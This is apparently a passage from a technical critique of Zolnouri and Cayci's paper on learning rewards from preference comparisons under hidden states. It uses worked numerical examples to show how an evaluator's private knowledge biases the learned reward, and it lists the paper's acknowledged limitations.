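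Many evaluators know things that the log doesn't record. Suppose the first run's return is either 4 higher or 2 lower than the second's, with equal probability, depending on a hidden state. An evaluator who knows only these probabilities and judges by the average gap of +1 picks the first run with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. An evaluator who can see the state picks it with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.98 in one case and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 in the other, which averages 0.55. A learner with perfect beliefs would infer a gap of 0.2 from that frequency instead of 1.

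The learner can even get the sign wrong. If the probabilities are 0.4 for the gain and 0.6 for the loss, the first run is still better on average, by 0.4, but the evaluator prefers it in only 46% of comparisons. This is misspecification, so more data won't remove it. It also affects one of the paper's motivating cases, in which a user's goal is hidden from a dialogue system, because users normally know their own goals. A learner could average σ over the possible state sequences instead of applying it to the average features. That would match the choices of an evaluator who sees the state, but the log-likelihood would no longer be concave in general, and Theorem 6.9 wouldn't apply.

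A similar problem arises because the belief at each step uses only the readings up to that step. An evaluator who watches the whole run may see, a second after the alarm, that the pedestrian was on the far side of the street, and will judge the earlier moment accordingly. The method for fitting the hidden-state model already uses later readings to estimate earlier states, but the reward features don't.

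Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge further limits. The condition on α can be too strict when the hidden state changes slowly or almost predictably. The true dynamics must belong to the assumed class of models, and the learned parameters must already be close to the true ones. The analysis also takes the recorded actions as given and compares the correct and learned beliefs on the same history. But once a robot acts on its own beliefs, a wrong belief changes its actions and therefore what it observes next. Zolnouri and Cayci leave this feedback, and training a policy on the learned reward, to future work.
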